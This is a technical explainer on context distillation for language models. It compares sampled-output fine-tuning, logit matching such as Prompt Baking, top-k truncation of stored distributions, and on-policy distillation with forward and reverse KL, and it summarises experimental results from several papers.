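Suppose the developer stores ten answers to the tea question, seven starting with "Aye" and three with "Sure". A student that fits this data perfectly gives those tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and gives "First" a probability of zero. Further training passes move the student closer to these probabilities. With logit matching, the loss at the first position is still minimised by probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whichever ten answers the developer drew. The difference is greater a few words later, because almost every prefix there occurs only once in the dataset. A student that fits the sampled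 text perfectly then gives the next stored token a probability of 1, meaning it has memorised the answers. Morad and colleagues make the general point that when the targets are probabilities, a student that matches the true probabilities minimises the loss on any dataset, whereas with single labels the minimum on a finite dataset is often reached by an overfitted model.

Developers avoid the worst of this by stopping early or sampling more answers. Still, the two losses share an optimum only on average over all the text the teacher could write, and a real dataset contains just some of that text.

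A distribution also carries information about answers that never appear in the data. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to match a large one on images of handwritten digits, with every 3 removed. The small network still misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of those errors occurred because a single setting, its bias toward answering "3", was too low. After the researchers corrected it, the network recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

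In the same way, one stored answer from the ship's cook contains hints about other answers the cook might have given, since the token probabilities at each position also rank the words the teacher didn't choose. A student learns only some of this. Hinton and colleagues note that probabilities as small as one in a million have very little influence on the loss, and they raised the temperature of both networks to increase the effect of such small differences.

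### The prefixes are still random

Logit matching removes sampling noise from the training target for each token, but the text before that token is still sampled. For example, a student that matches the teacher's distribution at the first position learns that 10% of answers should start with "First", but it learns how those answers continue only if the teacher samples one.

The earlier extension of the tea example shows how large this remaining noise can be. The forward KL at the second position was 0 after "Aye", 1 nat after "Sure" and 2 nats after "First". Logit matching computes each of these values exactly, but the value it computes depends on the first token the teacher drew. The average is 0.5 nats and the variance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 − 0.25 = 0.45, and only averaging over more answers can reduce this noise.

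Amini and colleagues proved the corresponding result for estimates of the KL between whole responses. The simplest estimate samples a response and adds up the log-ratios of its tokens. They kept the sampled prefixes but replaced each log-ratio with the exact KL between the two distributions at that position. The new estimate has the same average, its variance is never higher, and unlike the simple one, it can't be negative. How much lower the variance is, if at all, depends on how much of the randomness came from the individual tokens rather than from which prefixes were sampled.

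Experiments that isolate the effect of matching token probabilities suggest a moderate gain. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compares matching the teacher's probabilities over the full vocabulary with using only its probability for the sampled token on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. Full-vocabulary matching scored 84.1 and 60.0 on the two reported measures, against 82.1 and 57.3 for the single-token version. However, the students wrote their own training text and the single-token version used a reinforcement-learning loss, so the comparison does not test ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. *KL for a KL* (2026) attributes unstable training to the high variance of the same kind of single-token estimate.

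Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, provide some contrary evidence. They distilled reasoning skills from larger models into smaller ones and computed the KL over the full vocabulary, partly to avoid the extra variance of estimating it from sampled tokens. Their main conclusions held when they repeated the work with such estimates, so the noise was not large enough to overturn comparisons between methods. This does not show that the two kinds of estimate trained equally good students.

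### Prompt Baking

*Prompt Baking* is the best-known application of logit matching to prompts. Bhargava and colleagues treat the method as an operation that takes a model's weights and a prompt and returns new weights. These weights minimise the forward KL divergence between the prompted and baked models' distributions over whole texts.

They estimate this KL from samples. The prompted model, with its original weights, writes N responses of up to T tokens each. With c for the prompt and sₙₜ for the text of the n-th example before position t, the loss is

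L = (1/N) Σₙ Σₜ KL( p(· | c, sₙₜ) ‖ q(· | sₙₜ) ).

By the chain rule, this is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence between whole responses, up to the cut-off at T tokens. Bhargava and colleagues do not filter the responses or check whether they are correct.

Each response follows a question, so that the responses vary more. In the instruction experiments, the questions came from SQuAD, a public collection of questions about passages of text. Bhargava and colleagues found that starting from questions led more quickly to weights that worked on new inputs. The questions don't have to relate to the prompt, so a developer can use the same ones to bake in a prompt for a gloomy assistant or for a ship's cook. Baking changes only the weights of a LoRA adapter, and it often took as little as five minutes.

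The results, on a Llama 3 model, cover several kinds of prompt.

**Worked examples.** Bhargava and colleagues baked prompts containing solved problems with written-out reasoning, which usually improve a model's answers, into a model. On six benchmarks of mathematics, programming, science and common sense, the baked model without the prompt came within 1.4 percentage points of the original model with it, averaged over three training runs. The significance of this result depends on how much the prompt helped the original model. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the original model's scores with and without the examples differed by only 0.2 points, so a baked model could come within 1.4 points without learning anything from the prompt.

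**Instructions.** For prompts that tell the model to respond in a certain way, such as always sounding sad or repeating the user's words in reverse order, the baked models came within 8% of the prompted model on questions held back from training. *Prompt Baking* also reports how closely the sad model's response likelihoods tracked the prompted model's, but the text and the figure caption give different values, so it is better not to rely on either.

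**Other skills.** Bhargava and colleagues tested each of the six models with baked-in worked examples on all the benchmarks. Accuracy on tasks unrelated to the baked prompt fell by at most 3.4%. They attribute the drop to the baked examples distracting the model, as examples from a different task would in a prompt. The benchmarks contain only short problems with checkable answers, so they would not reveal changes in how the model converses or what it refuses to do.

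**News.** Bhargava and colleagues baked in a sentence reporting the arrest of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, in France in August 2024. They then baked a second sentence, reporting his release on bail, into the resulting model and wrote twenty questions to test it. The original model had finished training before either event.

| | Correct after baking | Correct with the prompt | Gap recovered |
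|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 5% | 5% | |
| Arrest only | 55% | 65% | 83% |
| Release only | 57.5% | 70% | 81% |
| Both | 77.5% | 80% | 97% |

With both sentences, the baked model almost equalled the prompted one, but the 2.5-point difference is only half a question on a twenty-question test. The losses are clearer in the rows for a single sentence. The model could also use what it had learned indirectly. With a report of a typhoon baked in, it advised a user in Japan who asked about going out without an umbrella to take one or stay indoors. But models sometimes invented related details if training stopped too early, and some tended to bring up recently baked news unasked. When two pieces of news contradicted each other, the outcome depended on which one was baked in last.

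**Personas.** On a benchmark that measures whether a model keeps to its persona over a long dialogue, the prompted model drifted from its instructions as the conversation grew, while the baked model stayed nearly constant and expressed the persona more strongly. This is useful to a developer who wants a stable character, but an exact copy of the prompted model would have drifted too. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that baking loses some detail of the prompted model's behaviour and that this loss happens to help here. Another possibility is that the single answers used in training capture the teacher's behaviour only before it drifts.

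### Half-baking, re-prompting and Prompt Pursuit

Because baking moves the weights step by step from the unprompted to the prompted behaviour, a developer can stop partway, which Bhargava and colleagues call half-baking. When they baked in the prompt for a sad assistant, the negativity of the model's answers rose smoothly during training from the unprompted level to the prompted one. A half-baked model wrote moderately sad answers, whereas an equal mixture of the two models' distributions would have switched between neutral and despairing ones. This kind of control is hard to get from wording alone, since a small change to a prompt can have a large effect or none.

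A developer can also strengthen the prompt's effect beyond the original target by giving the baked model the prompt again. On several benchmarks, the re-prompted model beat the original model with the same prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 1.4 percentage points above the 79.6% that Meta had published for Llama 3 with the same examples. The baked model evidently still responds to the prompt, although its weights already contain most of the prompt's effect.

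If prompting the baked model strengthens the behaviour, one can bake that stronger behaviour in and repeat. Prompt Pursuit takes this to the limit of one training step per round. The teacher is no longer the original model with the prompt but the current student with the prompt, and the loss becomes

KL( q̄(· | c, s) ‖ q(· | s) ),

where the bar means that training treats the teacher's weights as fixed during each step. The target therefore moves ahead of the student as it learns. The loss reaches zero only when adding the prompt no longer changes the model's predictions. On the instruction prompts, models trained this way gained 15 to 40% in accuracy over the original prompted model, a result Bhargava and colleagues call preliminary.

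Strictly speaking, training towards a moving target is no longer context distillation as defined here, because the aim is not to act as the original model would with the prompt. It works well when more of the behaviour is always better, as with an instruction to reverse the user's words. But a persona can be overdone. A ship's cook who says "aye" in half of his answers may be charming, but training towards a moving target does not keep the rate at half.

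### How many probabilities the student needs

To test whether the full distribution matters, Bhargava and colleagues varied how many of the teacher's top logits the student trained on, using the prompt for reversing the user's input. The settings ranged from the full distribution to only the most probable token, which they compare to ordinary cross-entropy training. For a dataset of a given size, the student needed a minimum number of logits to learn to follow the instruction on new inputs. They suspect that this minimum falls as the dataset grows, so a developer could use fewer logits with more examples.

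This is the most direct evidence in *Prompt Baking* for preferring distributions, but it is weak. The paper gives no figures for the threshold. The single-token version also differs from sampled-output fine-tuning because it always trains the student on the teacher's most probable token. That student learns to say "Aye" every time, so it can fail where a student trained on samples does well. Bhargava and colleagues never compare their loss with plain fine-tuning on the sampled tokens of the same responses.

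The choice of task makes the result harder to interpret. When a model reverses a sentence, it has almost no choice about the next word, so a teacher that does the task well should be nearly certain at every position. If the full distribution helps only by reducing variance, it should then help little. The model may have been worse at the task, and less certain, than one would expect from the instruction. Or the ranking of the alternatives may have helped for a reason other than lower noise, as it did with the missing digit.

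Some of the explanations Bhargava and colleagues offer for their results do not depend on logits. They attribute the method's resistance to overfitting to using the same model as teacher and student, so that the weight changes fit the way the model already reasons. Fine-tuning a model on text it wrote under the prompt also uses the same model in both roles. A controlled comparison would be needed to determine how much of Prompt Baking's success comes from this and how much from matching the distribution.

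### Storing the distributions

The practical objection to logit matching is the storage it requires. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At two bytes per probability, the distribution at one position takes about 257 kilobytes. A million tokens of training text therefore need about 257 gigabytes, while the text itself takes only a few megabytes. For the much larger datasets used to train models from scratch, *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates 128 petabytes for a trillion tokens, at only one byte per probability.

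A developer can avoid storing the teacher's distributions by running the teacher during training and discarding each distribution after use. This is practical for a single prompt, though the teacher has to process the answers again on every pass, and the distributions still have to fit in the processor's memory. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each of the two models produces about a gigabyte of probabilities. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* mentions that its better scores came with higher peak memory use.

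The usual remedy is top-k truncation. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that a few tokens hold most of the teacher's probability at nearly all positions.

Anshumann and colleagues showed what goes wrong when the teacher is less sure. If the loss includes only the tokens in the top k, the gradient on the logit of token i is no longer q(i) − p(i) but

a × q(i) − p(i),

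where a is the total probability of the tokens kept and p(i) counts as zero for the rest. Suppose the developer keeps "Aye" and "Sure", so that a is 0.9. Once the student has learned the correct probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradients ought to be zero. They are −0.06, −0.03 and 0.09, so training goes on raising the first two tokens and lowering "First". It stops at 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The student has learned an exaggerated version of the teacher, and more data will not correct it, because the error points the same way in every example. This happens even if the developer does not rescale the kept probabilities to add up to one.

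Anshumann and colleagues measured the damage by training students with 300 million parameters on web text, with a teacher ten times as large. The table gives each student's loss on the text (lower is better) and its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and how often it is right.

| Target | Tokens kept | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word of the text, no teacher | | 2.81 | 1.2% |
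| Top-k | 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top-k | 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top-k | 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Top-k plus remainder | 50 | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| Random sampling | 12 | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full distribution | All | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Truncating the teacher's distribution to 12 tokens was worse than having no teacher. The developers recovered much of the lost performance by pooling the discarded tokens into one extra category, as Askell and colleagues had done. The kept tokens then receive the same gradient as under the full distribution. The loss also trains the student to match the pool's total probability, but not how that probability is divided among the pooled tokens. The pool matters even when it holds very little probability. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses one for reasoning models and finds that performance drops without it, although it adds little to the total KL.

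Anshumann and colleagues' method draws tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and stores how often each one came up. With 50 draws per position, they got about 12 different tokens on average. In the tea example, 50 draws might give "Aye" 31 times, "Sure" 13 times and "First" 6 times, making the target probabilities 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12. At any single position, this is usually a rougher approximation than the top 12 tokens would give. But the sampling errors are as likely to go one way as the other, so they cancel over many positions, while truncation errors accumulate. The researchers checked this by comparing the gradients each method produced on a model's weights with those from the full distribution. Random sampling gave gradients in nearly the same direction, 4 degrees off, compared with 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens and 30 degrees for the top 300.

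Each stored token takes three bytes, with 17 bits for its place in the vocabulary and 7 for the count. Storing twelve tokens per position takes 36 bytes, so a million tokens of text need about 36 megabytes instead of 256 gigabytes. Training ran only about 10% slower than ordinary fine-tuning. The results carried over to a three-billion-parameter student with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher. Random sampling reached a loss of 2.35 there, close to the 2.34 from the full distribution. Using the top 50 tokens gave 2.40, which was worse than the 2.37 of a student trained without a teacher.

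These experiments concern training from scratch on web pages, where many next words are often plausible. A prompted chat model answering a question usually puts most of its probability on fewer words, so truncation discards less and does less harm, but using distributions also helps less. A developer who wants the benefit of logit matching should be most wary of cutting off the tail where the teacher spreads its probability over many words. With a persona prompt, an exaggerated distribution would make the character use his favourite expressions too often and his rarer ones hardly at all.

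Stored distributions are also less flexible than stored text, because each one was computed for an exact prefix. Anshumann and colleagues discovered this by accident when they shuffled the training documents differently for the teacher and the student, so that unrelated text came before the same passage. Because of this mismatch alone, they recovered 90% of the full method's advantage instead of 96%. A developer who rewrites part of an answer also has to run the teacher again on everything after the change.

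Randomly sampling more tokens per position moves the target from that of sampled-output fine-tuning, which uses one draw, towards the full distribution, which would take an unlimited number. Drawing N tokens divides the variance of the gradient by N, so the variance of 0.54 in the tea example falls to about 0.011 with 50 draws, and to half of that with the 100 that Snell and colleagues used. A few tokens per position seem to give most of the improvement. In Anshumann and colleagues' smallest setting, which averaged 2.4 different tokens per position, the loss was 2.77, two-thirds of the way from 2.81 without a teacher to 2.75 with the full distribution. They did not test a single draw from the teacher.

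## The case for training on the student's own text

Sampled-output fine-tuning and Prompt Baking both train the student on text that the prompted teacher wrote, but after deployment the student has to continue its own text. According to the third position, this mismatch matters more than the choice between single tokens and full distributions, so the student should train on answers it writes itself.

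### How small errors compound

Suppose the student has mostly learned to answer like a ship's cook, but opens one reply with "Sure, here is how to make tea". The teacher seldom wrote such openings, so the training text contains few examples of how the cook would continue from one. The student may return to its ordinary voice, and each ordinary sentence makes another one more likely.

The number of wrong tokens grows faster than the length of the response. Suppose that at each token the student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving familiar text, and that every token from then on is wrong. A response of 100 tokens then contains about 5 wrong tokens on average, and a response of 200 tokens about 19. If the student could recover immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

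Song and Zheng trace this argument to DAgger, a 2011 method for training a system to copy an expert. If the learner makes errors at rate ε on the expert's examples, its total loss over T steps can grow in proportion to εT² in the worst case. DAgger trains the learner on the expert's actions in situations the learner actually reaches. The loss then grows more slowly with T, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can learn from the corrections.

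The worst case is too pessimistic for most context distillation, because the student starts as a copy of a competent model. When its text diverges from what the teacher would write, it loses the effect of the prompt but usually still writes a normal answer rather than nonsense.

### The on-policy procedure

On-policy context distillation applies DAgger's remedy to prompts. Each training step works as follows.

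1. The student receives a user input without the prompt and writes a response.
2. The frozen teacher receives the prompt, the same input and the student's response. It writes nothing, but computes its token distribution at every position of the response.
3. The training program computes the reverse KL between the two distributions at each position and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.
4. The updated student writes new responses for the next step.

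If the student opens with "Sure", the teacher's distribution after "Sure" shows how the cook would continue. The loss also penalizes the opening, because the student gave "Sure" more probability than the teacher did.

Two earlier methods, MiniLLM and Agarwal and colleagues' generalized knowledge distillation, brought student-written text into language model distillation. MiniLLM minimises the reverse KL over whole responses and accounts for how each token changes the prefixes that follow.

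In 2026, AI laboratories mainly use on-policy distillation to merge several specialist models into one. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4's developers trained a separate expert for each domain with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on rewards for its outputs. They then trained a single student on text it had generated, minimizing its reverse KL divergence from the experts. NVIDIA used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. GLM-5's developers used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore abilities that later training had weakened.

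The training of Cursor's coding model, Composer 2.5, comes closest to context distillation. Its developers add a hint describing the desired behaviour to the context, and the model with the hint serves as the teacher for the model without it.

The laboratories usually argue for on-policy distillation on the grounds that a teacher gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning often gives one number for a whole attempt. But matching logits on the teacher's text also gives feedback on every token, so the popularity of on-policy distillation is weak evidence that the student, rather than the teacher, should write the training text.

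### On-Policy Context Distillation

In the main test with prompts, Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts that other researchers had optimised for particular tasks. The medical prompt is a paragraph asking for accurate, well-reasoned answers to medical questions, and its test is multiple choice. The safety prompt gives five guidelines for assessing statements, and in its test the model must decide whether a text is offensive or hateful.

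Training lasted 50 steps with a batch size of 128, or 6,400 responses of up to 512 tokens each. Ye and colleagues computed the reverse KL over the student's 256 most probable tokens. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student. For comparison, they trained other students off-policy, using forward KL to match the teacher's distributions on text the teacher had generated. The table shows accuracy in percent.

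| Prompt and model | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

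The on-policy student scored higher in five of the six cases, and its average lead across all six was 2.3 points. Each test had about 500 questions, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points. Llama-3.2-3B's 5.3-point lead on the medical prompt is hard to attribute to chance, but leads of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

Ye and colleagues also distilled lessons that a model had written about its own earlier attempts at mathematics problems and simple text games. These contexts could be up to 16,384 tokens for mathematics and 8,192 for games. On mathematics, the on-policy student scored 79.7% and the off-policy student 78.5%. On Frozen Lake, a game where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, they scored 26.5% and 22.9%, but scores varied between runs by more than the gap between the two students. When the researchers first selected the lessons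 that helped most on other problems, the on-policy student led by 1.4 points on mathematics, 3.1 on Frozen Lake and 2.3 on Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes a box to a target.

The method also worked with a larger teacher. Smaller models improved when an eight-billion-parameter model read its own lessons and acted as their teacher, whereas putting those lessons directly into the smaller models' prompts could make their performance worse.

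Ye and colleagues used IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, to see whether the training damaged other abilities. After training on Frozen Lake, the on-policy student scored 67.1%, close to the original model's 67.3%, while the off-policy student scored 65.1%. On mathematics and Sokoban, the two methods differed by half a point or less. In another experiment, they distilled the safety prompt from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model into a three-billion-parameter one and tested the smaller model on medical questions. The on-policy student kept its original accuracy and scored about 4 points above the off-policy student.

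These results depend on the frozen teacher. When Ye and colleagues updated the teacher together with the student, accuracy was 18.8% instead of 53.9% on Sokoban and 50.0% instead of 56.8% on the medical prompt. On Sokoban, the original model scored 9.4% without the lessons and 48.4% with them, so the student with the moving teacher recovered only 24% of the gap. They note that a slowly updated average of the student's weights makes a steadier teacher. A moving teacher can still work, since Prompt Pursuit uses one and improved accuracy on instruction prompts.

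### What the comparison leaves open

The two students differ in both the source of their training text and the direction of the KL, so either could explain the difference in accuracy. The baseline used logit matching, so the experiment does not show how on-policy training compares with sampled-output fine-tuning, the simplest method.

Another problem is that Ye and colleagues saved the student every two steps and selected checkpoints by their accuracy on the test itself. For the system prompts, they averaged the best three. With 25 checkpoints to choose from, some will score well by luck. The original model with the prompt had only one version, so the comparison exaggerates the students' lead over it. The effect on the comparison between the two students is harder to predict. Selecting the best checkpoints favours erratic runs, and the on-policy runs improved more steadily.

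Accuracy also doesn't measure how closely the student matches the prompted model. On the medical prompt, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 241% of the gap, whereas a perfect copy would have recovered 100%. For the lessons, Ye and colleagues suggest that the student gains from training problems the original model never saw. On the safety prompt, the same Llama model scored 30.7% before training, worse than guessing on a yes-or-no task. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, so part of the later gain may come from learning to give one.

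### Studies that separate the writer from the loss

In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison of all three positions. Their teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, received a chemistry question together with its correct answer, while each student started from the same weights and received only the question. They then tested the students on new chemistry questions and on six general benchmarks.

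| Loss | Writer of the text | Chemistry accuracy | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 34.2% | |
| Sampled tokens | Teacher | 65.0% | −6.64 points |
| Forward KL | Teacher | 65.3% | −6.65 points |
| Forward KL | Student | 71.0% | −4.47 points |
| Forward KL | Both, token by token | 73.5% | −1.38 points |

Training on sampled tokens or full distributions made almost no difference when the teacher wrote the text. Switching to the student's own text raised accuracy by almost 6 points. This is good evidence for the third position, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled because Talaei and colleagues also had the on-policy student write out its reasoning in a set format and left the first five tokens out of its loss.

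In the last row, the student writes by default, but the teacher supplies the next token wherever the two distributions differ strongly. The result suggests that the best training text can include some tokens from the teacher.

*Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used forward KL over the full vocabulary for both kinds of text. A student with 1.7 billion parameters learned to solve logic problems from a teacher with four or eight billion. The student either answered directly or translated the problem into formal logic for a solver program. Across 24 paired comparisons, training on the student's own text had the higher average accuracy in 23, with a mean lead of 2.7 points. But in half of the comparisons the teacher received no extra context, so those are ordinary distillation from a larger model. Each figure comes from a single training run.

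Who writes the training text may matter more when the text is longer. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into one with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics, using text written by either the teacher or the student and testing both directions of the KL with each. When training covered only the first 128 tokens of each response, the choice of writer hardly affected average accuracy. When it covered up to 4,096 tokens, students trained on their own text scored 3.55 points higher than those trained on the teacher's. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, because the student has more time to drift away from the teacher's text in a longer response.

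Piskorz and colleagues, who also varied the two factors separately, found no consistent advantage for training on the student's text or the teacher's. Averaged over three reasoning tasks, the best on-policy setting reached 72% and the best off-policy setting 73%. However, their teachers' responses averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. In another experiment on mathematics, where responses averaged 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL did best, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

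Even in the experiments with short responses, students trained on their own text did better on harder versions of Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. After training on puzzles with three numbers, these on-policy students scored 10 to 15% higher than the others on puzzles with four. This lead did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

Most of this evidence does not come from fixed prompts. Talaei and colleagues gave the teacher a different correct answer for each question, whereas a persona or values prompt stays the same for every question. This difference can affect results. In seven of eight experiments by Yu and colleagues, giving the teacher a few general sentences on formatting led to accuracy on new datasets that was 4 to 17 points higher than giving it correct solutions did.

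### Forward and reverse KL in practice

On-policy methods usually use reverse KL, but the student's text works with either direction. The gradients show what each direction would teach a student in the tea example. For forward KL, the gradient on a token's logit is the familiar q(v) − p(v), student minus teacher. For reverse KL, it is

q(v) × ( log [ q(v) / p(v) ] − KL(q ‖ p) ).

The teacher again gives probabilities of 0.6 to "Aye", 0.3 to "Sure" and 0.1 to "First". The table compares the earlier student with one that almost never outputs "Aye". A negative number means training raises the logit.

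| Student's probabilities | KL | "Aye" | "Sure" | "First" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | Forward | −0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | Reverse | −0.236 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| 0.001, 0.666, 0.333 | Forward | −0.599 | 0.366 | 0.233 |
| 0.001, 0.666, 0.333 | Reverse | −0.007 | −0.085 | 0.092 |

For the second student, forward KL pushes "Aye" up about eighty times as strongly as reverse KL does. Reverse KL mainly moves probability from "First" to "Sure", because it corrects the balance between words the student already uses. It would eventually raise "Aye" too, but training may end before then. Truncation makes this worse, because Ye and colleagues' loss leaves out "Aye" if it falls outside the student's 256 most probable tokens.

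This is a particular problem for context distillation, where the prompt may require words the unprompted model almost never produces. When Piskorz and colleagues instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish, on-policy students trained with reverse KL mostly continued to answer in English. Students trained with the other three combinations of writer and KL direction switched almost completely to Spanish. The researchers suggest that once a student has begun in English, the teacher also gives high probability to English continuations, despite its instruction. They present this effect as a possible benefit because it keeps the teacher's incidental style out of the student. But if the prompt is meant to set a style, the distillation has failed.

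The evidence on which KL direction gives better accuracy is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy was 2.45 points higher with reverse KL than with forward KL. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, forward KL scored between 71% and 73% under every combination of writer and learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and did better on the student's text. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares the two directions on student-written answers to science questions and reports higher scores for forward KL at most checkpoints. However, it estimated reverse KL from sampled tokens, so the direction was not the only difference.

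Reverse KL can also make the student's distributions too narrow. In Zhao and colleagues' long training runs, the students' entropy fell almost to zero and their answers grew until they hit the length limit. On one mathematics benchmark, a student trained on its own text with reverse KL scored 47.4%, and its answers averaged 8,189 tokens, three tokens below the limit. A student trained with forward KL scored 46.4%, and its answers averaged 2,031 tokens. A mixture weighted mostly toward forward KL retained most of the accuracy and kept the answers from growing.

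So the usual pairing of student-written text with reverse KL is not always the best choice. Forward KL on the student's text still corrects the student's mistakes, and it more directly teaches the words to which the teacher assigns high probability.

### Why on-policy training may forget less

Fine-tuning a model on new behaviour can weaken its other abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) and *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argue that on-policy training reduces this forgetting.

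A likely reason is that the student's own text is already probable under its weights, so training on it mostly shifts probability among outputs the student might have produced anyway. Text from another source can contain sequences the student would almost never write, and making them probable may take larger changes to the weights, with more side effects on unrelated inputs. *RL's Razor* makes a similar argument: many different models can solve a new task, and on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original in KL divergence.

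This argument has less force for context distillation. In reinforcement learning, many ways of answering may earn the same reward, so training can settle on the one closest to the starting model. In context distillation, the target after any given prefix is a single distribution, whether the student or the teacher wrote the prefix. Who writes the prefixes can still affect which weight changes the student makes to match that target, and how those changes affect its behavior on other inputs.

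The earlier evidence often came from comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which differ in much more than who writes the training text. Piskorz and colleagues therefore tested the claim while holding the rest of the training fixed. At the lower of two learning rates, average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, five times as large, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Who wrote the text made little difference at either rate. With forward KL, using the lower learning rate also barely reduced accuracy on the new task.

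Other comparisons favour on-policy training. Ye and colleagues found the differences of up to about 4 points described above. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a context-aware teacher's successful programming answers led to more forgetting and lower programming accuracy than on-policy self-distillation. The fine-tuned student learned from a single token at each position, so the methods again differed in more than who wrote the training text.

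In Talaei and colleagues' chemistry experiment, on-policy training reduced the average loss on general tests by about 2.2 points compared with off-policy training at the same learning rate. Most of that difference came from a programming test, on which the on-policy student scored 73.8% and the off-policy students about 64%. On IFEval, the on-policy student did almost as badly as the others, falling from 72.9% to 49.5%. The student trained on mixed text scored 66.8%, but Talaei and colleagues trained it at a lower learning rate. Given Piskorz and colleagues' results, the lower rate may account for part of its advantage.

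On-policy data therefore seems to reduce forgetting in some settings, but a developer should try a lower learning rate first. Lowering the learning rate takes less compute because the student doesn't have to generate new text throughout training.

### Other ways on-policy distillation fails

The student's text can reach a point where the prompt makes little difference to the teacher's predictions. Talaei and colleagues give the example of a question about a company's marketing team. The teacher, which has information about the company, begins to describe who leads the team, while the student begins a generic description. After that beginning, the teacher also assigns high probability to generic continuations, so the student learns little from its distributions. On chemistry questions, the forward KL was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of a student's response as in the last. After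 position 512, it was one-seventeenth as large as at positions 5 to 8.

This limits the argument from compounding errors, because the teacher may correct an answer least when it has drifted from the prompt. A prompt to speak as a ship's cook might work better here than a factual context, since the teacher can resume the cook's voice in any sentence. But the Spanish experiment shows that a long stretch of text in one style can also override an instruction.

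The teacher can also be wrong. After a mistaken step, it predicts what follows that text, and Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can mislead the student there. The risk is greatest in long chains of reasoning and smaller for a persona, where a sentence in the wrong voice does not make the next one harder to write correctly.

Some implementations save memory by using only the teacher's probability for the token the student sampled. If the teacher gives that token a low probability, training lowers its logit and raises those of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities under the student. In the tea example, penalizing "First" would mostly raise "Sure", because the student already outputs it often, even though the teacher gives "Aye" a higher probability. Using the teacher's full distribution avoids this problem.

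Long training can also undo earlier progress. *Learning from the Self-future* (2026) applies on-policy self-distillation to diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In some settings, performance peaked and then collapsed. A student can also score well without the prompt but do worse when the prompt is restored. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in most of their experiments in *When Context Returns*.

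Several remedies bring back some of the teacher's text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* recommends a "cold start", in which the student trains first on the teacher's text and then on its own. For a persona prompt, this would make words such as "Aye" probable enough for reverse KL to act on them. Talaei and colleagues' method shifts gradually from the teacher's text to the student's. In one task, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training and only 1 to 5% by the end, because the two models came to disagree less often.

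## How much training data each method needs

In theory, logit matching should need less data than sampled-output fine-tuning because its targets are less noisy, but theory doesn't predict how much less. Most measurements come from experiments where the prompt is a document and the student answers questions about it from memory. These experiments are easy to score because each question has a right answer, which the original model often can't give without the document.

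### A direct comparison on facts

*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct comparison. It used four collections of about 200 documents each, taken from Amazon reviews, Wikipedia, the New York Times and Reddit, with 1,000 test questions per collection. A model wrote 30 training questions for each test question, using only the documents. The teacher answered the training questions with the relevant document in its prompt. The student, a copy of the teacher with a LoRA adapter, then trained on those questions without the document.

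Both methods used the same training questions, adapter size and training time. Logit matching used forward KL over the full vocabulary. A language model graded the test answers. The researchers checked 1,000 of its grades by hand and found that about 2% were clearly wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B.

| Documents | Original, no document | Sampled-output fine-tuning | Logit matching | Original, with the right document |
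|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 22.1 | 75.9 | 86.1 | 94.7 |
| Wikipedia | 61.2 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
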